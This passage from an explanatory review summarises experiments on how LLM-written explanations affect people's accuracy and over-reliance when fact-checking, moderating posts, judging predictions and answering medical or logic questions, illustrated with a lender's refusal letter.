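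On phones, some of the long texts ran past the bottom of the screen, and 69 of the 300 people who rated them never scrolled down. Wang and colleagues think some readers may have relied on the first argument, which said the tweet was hateful. When they removed those 69 ratings, even fewer tweets changed label. This fits their explanation, but people who scroll may also be more careful in general, and the removal left some tweets with fewer than three ratings.

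### Checking claims with one side or both

Fact-checking gives researchers a firmer standard, because a claim's truth doesn't depend on other readers' opinions. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used 200 claims based on Wikipedia and written to be hard to judge. Half were true. Each of 80 crowdworkers judged 20 claims, with one of five kinds of help.

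ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, received ten Wikipedia paragraphs with each claim and explained whether the claim was true. It was right 78% of the time. For the two-sided version, it argued separately that the claim was true and that it was false. The table shows how often the crowdworkers judged correctly when ChatGPT's one-sided explanation had the right answer and when it had the wrong one.

| What readers saw | One-sided explanation right | One-sided explanation wrong |
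| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Readers given a wrong one-sided explanation did worse than chance. They often said that the text looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT. A loan applicant who knows nothing about the lender's classifier is in much the same position.

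When readers did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT was given a roundabout claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It called the claim false, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. Readers have no such clue when a false explanation is consistent, as with the invented letter about income.

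Two-sided explanations significantly raised accuracy, from 35% to 56%, where the one-sided explanation was wrong, but significantly lowered it, from 87% to 73%, where the one-sided explanation was right. Readers had to choose between two arguments, and the wrong one could be convincing. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but repeated the false ranking and attributed it to Wikipedia when arguing for it.

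Readers of two-sided explanations based 41.8% of their judgements on which side was stronger. In another 26.9%, both sides pointed to the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the wrong one. A more capable LLM might fail less often, and readers would lose that clue.

Readers were about as accurate overall with the Wikipedia paragraphs (73%) as with the one-sided explanations (74%), and showed much less over-reliance, but they needed 2.5 minutes per claim instead of one. The two-sided explanations led to no higher accuracy than the paragraphs. Giving readers both the paragraphs and a one-sided explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim and didn't significantly improve on either alone.

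### When two-sided text is worth its cost

Whether two-sided text helps overall depends on how often the LLM is right. Call that share p. In the study by Si and colleagues, readers' overall accuracy would be roughly:

one-sided: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

two-sided: 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is 0.6. In general:

break-even p = gain when the LLM is wrong / (gain when it is wrong + loss when it is right)

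The break-even accuracy here is 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.14) = 0.6. ChatGPT was right more often than that, so readers made more correct judgements in total with one-sided explanations. A lender might still prefer two-sided explanations if wrongly accepting a bad decision does more harm than wrongly questioning a good one. The calculation holds only if readers would treat a more reliable LLM's explanations the same way, which may not be true.

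A newer moderation trial found a larger gain and a smaller loss. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 people in Germany looked through 12 social media posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose the provision of German criminal law that applied to each illegal post. One group had no help. Another saw one suggested provision with a short reason, and the third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none recommended. Both groups with help got good advice on one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice on the other.

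When the advice was wrong, 74.0% of people given two-sided arguments chose the right provision, compared with 46.0% of those given a single suggestion. When the advice was right, the figures were 82.0% and 86.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. From these figures, the two formats would lead to equally many right choices if the advice were right about 86% of the time (0.28 / (0.28 + 0.047)), but this is a rough estimate because the 4.7-point difference is so uncertain. Two-sided arguments also took longer to use. When the advice was right, the median decision time was 236 seconds, compared with 204 for a single suggestion.

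This is stronger evidence for two-sided text than the tweet study, because the researchers had a legal answer to check against. The result is also striking because, when the advice was wrong, the two-sided text gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision than for its rivals. The benefit was greatest when the wrong provision closely resembled the right one. When it was plainly irrelevant, many people rejected it even when it was the only suggestion.

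Choosing the right provision more often didn't lead participants to write better reasons for their reports or make them more lenient. When the advice pointed to a related but overly broad provision, 91.7% of those given two-sided arguments chose a severe action such as removing the post, compared with 81.5% of those given one suggestion, though the difference could be due to chance.

In both trials, the two-sided versions added opposing arguments and also removed the recommendation, so some of the benefit may come from hiding the LLM's answer. A refusal letter can't hide the decision, but a lender could give its reviewing staff the arguments for each label before telling them which one the classifier chose.

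*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a similar pattern in people answering difficult factual questions with an LLM's help. Seeing arguments for both answers made them more accurate in the rare cases where the LLM was wrong, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest showing arguments for both sides only when the system is unsure. That would avoid most of the downside, but it wouldn't help when the system is confident and wrong.

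### Whether good prose raises trust without improving decisions

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether well-written explanations help readers make decisions, using LLMs rather than people as the readers. The explanations covered a program that predicts a household's electricity use in the coming week, mainly from its use in earlier weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the SHAP values for 60 predictions into texts of up to 200 words. In an earlier study with the same procedure, automatic quality ratings averaged 4.29 out of 5 for GPT-4o's explanations and 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1's.

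The same two LLMs then acted as readers in five experiments, making 2,730 judgements in total. They could see the prediction, the program's inputs and the SHAP values whether or not they were given an explanation. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Task | Correct, no explanation | Correct, with explanation | Confidence, no explanation | Confidence, with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
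| Estimate the size of the prediction's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| The same task, repeated | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Say how changed inputs would affect the prediction | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Estimate the error after five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Recognise predictions based on falsified data | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

In the fourth experiment, only the worked examples contained explanations. The second experiment also included explanations written for a different week. Readers given these were right 45.8% of the time, and their average confidence was 3.90, almost as high as with the correct explanations. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that any text raised confidence, regardless of its content.

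The evidence that the explanations raise readers' confidence is weak. Correct explanations raised it significantly only in the second experiment, by 0.14 points, and the rise with mismatched explanations was not quite significant. In the first experiment, SHAP values and statistics about the program's accuracy had raised confidence from 3.33 to 3.81 before readers saw any explanation.

Readers were slightly more accurate with explanations in three of the first four experiments, and the margins of error are wide enough to include a modest benefit. The study had no badly written explanations for comparison, so it can't show that good prose caused any of the effects. An LLM's confidence rating is also a poor stand-in for a person's trust. Hong and Roth found that LLMs and people often made different predictions from the same material. The study therefore only weakly supports the claim that good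 prose raises trust without improving decisions.

Its clearest result comes from the experiment with falsified data, the only one with a significant difference in accuracy. The researchers made earlier electricity use look too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones, then ran the program again. The explanations described the new SHAP values without mentioning that the inputs made no sense. With these explanations, the LLM readers recognised only half as many of the unreliable predictions. They also called slightly more of the ordinary predictions reliable, 98.3% instead of 95.0%, so the explanations seem to have made them more accepting in general. A lender could have the same problem if somebody mistyped an applicant's income. A letter that accurately described how the classifier used the wrong figure could make the refusal seem reasonable to a reviewer, although the applicant might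 spot the mistake if the letter stated the figure.

Trials with people offer better evidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw either a written explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a map of the important parts of the picture. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation or map. Confidence barely changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation or map. This matches the claim, though the figures combine the written explanations with the maps.

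*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to lending. The 320 participants predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

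The explanations didn't significantly change participants' accuracy. People followed GPT-4o more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. More persuasive writing didn't increase reliance further. The extremely persuasive texts used exaggerated language, which may have put readers off, and people took longer to decide after reading them. There was no good evidence that explanations affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

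*From Text to Trust* (2025) found that LLM-written analyses did not significantly change people's accuracy or over-reliance when they predicted incomes or whether offenders would reoffend.

These results seem less favourable to explanations than those of Si and colleagues, whose readers did much better with a one-sided explanation than with only the claim. But that study had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so the verdict itself may have produced much of the gain, as the AI's answer did in the visual puzzles.

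### Giving readers something to check

Explanations did improve decisions in another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which used logic questions from the US law school admission test. They chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 answered 60% of them correctly. Each of 80 people answered ten questions with one of four kinds of help.

| Help | Overall accuracy | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
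| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and probabilities for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

People with ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They also did better than ChatGPT-5 alone, but they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. Each group had only 20 people, so the figures could easily change in a larger trial.

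The type of task may explain why these explanations worked. A logic question contains everything a reader needs to check each step of the explanation, and a faulty step may show where the LLM went wrong. A description of a visual puzzle is harder to check against the picture, and a reader can't tell from a student's age and study time whether the student will pass. The refused applicant has the application form but not the classifier, so they can't confirm that the length of the loan mattered more than the missed payment.

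*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. One remedy is to show readers the evidence behind an explanation.

In the same 2025 paper, sources increased readers' reliance on right answers and reduced their reliance on wrong ones. Readers also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies.

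Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to check claims, giving them an AI's verdict and two documents they could open. People used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. Explanations did not significantly change these rates. But 83% of people without an explanation opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations.

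In this study, unlike the one by Si and colleagues, people who saw both explanations and evidence rejected most of the wrong verdicts. They had two documents to read instead of ten paragraphs, and they could choose "do more research" instead of deciding whether the claim was true. Either difference could have made it easier to reject a wrong verdict.

Even experts can misread the evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin conditions alone, then saw an answer from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, with links to medical sources. They judged whether each source supported the system's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

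The doctors' opinion of the sources made a large difference in both directions:

| Situation | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor wrong, system right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, system wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Apparent support from a source was a useful sign that the system's answer was correct. The system was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question saw support, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

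The sources may not have caused all of these changes. The researchers didn't assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random, and a doctor who already found the system's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Also, no group saw the answers without sources. A trial that gave some doctors the answer alone could show how many of the 23 abandoned answers were due to the sources.
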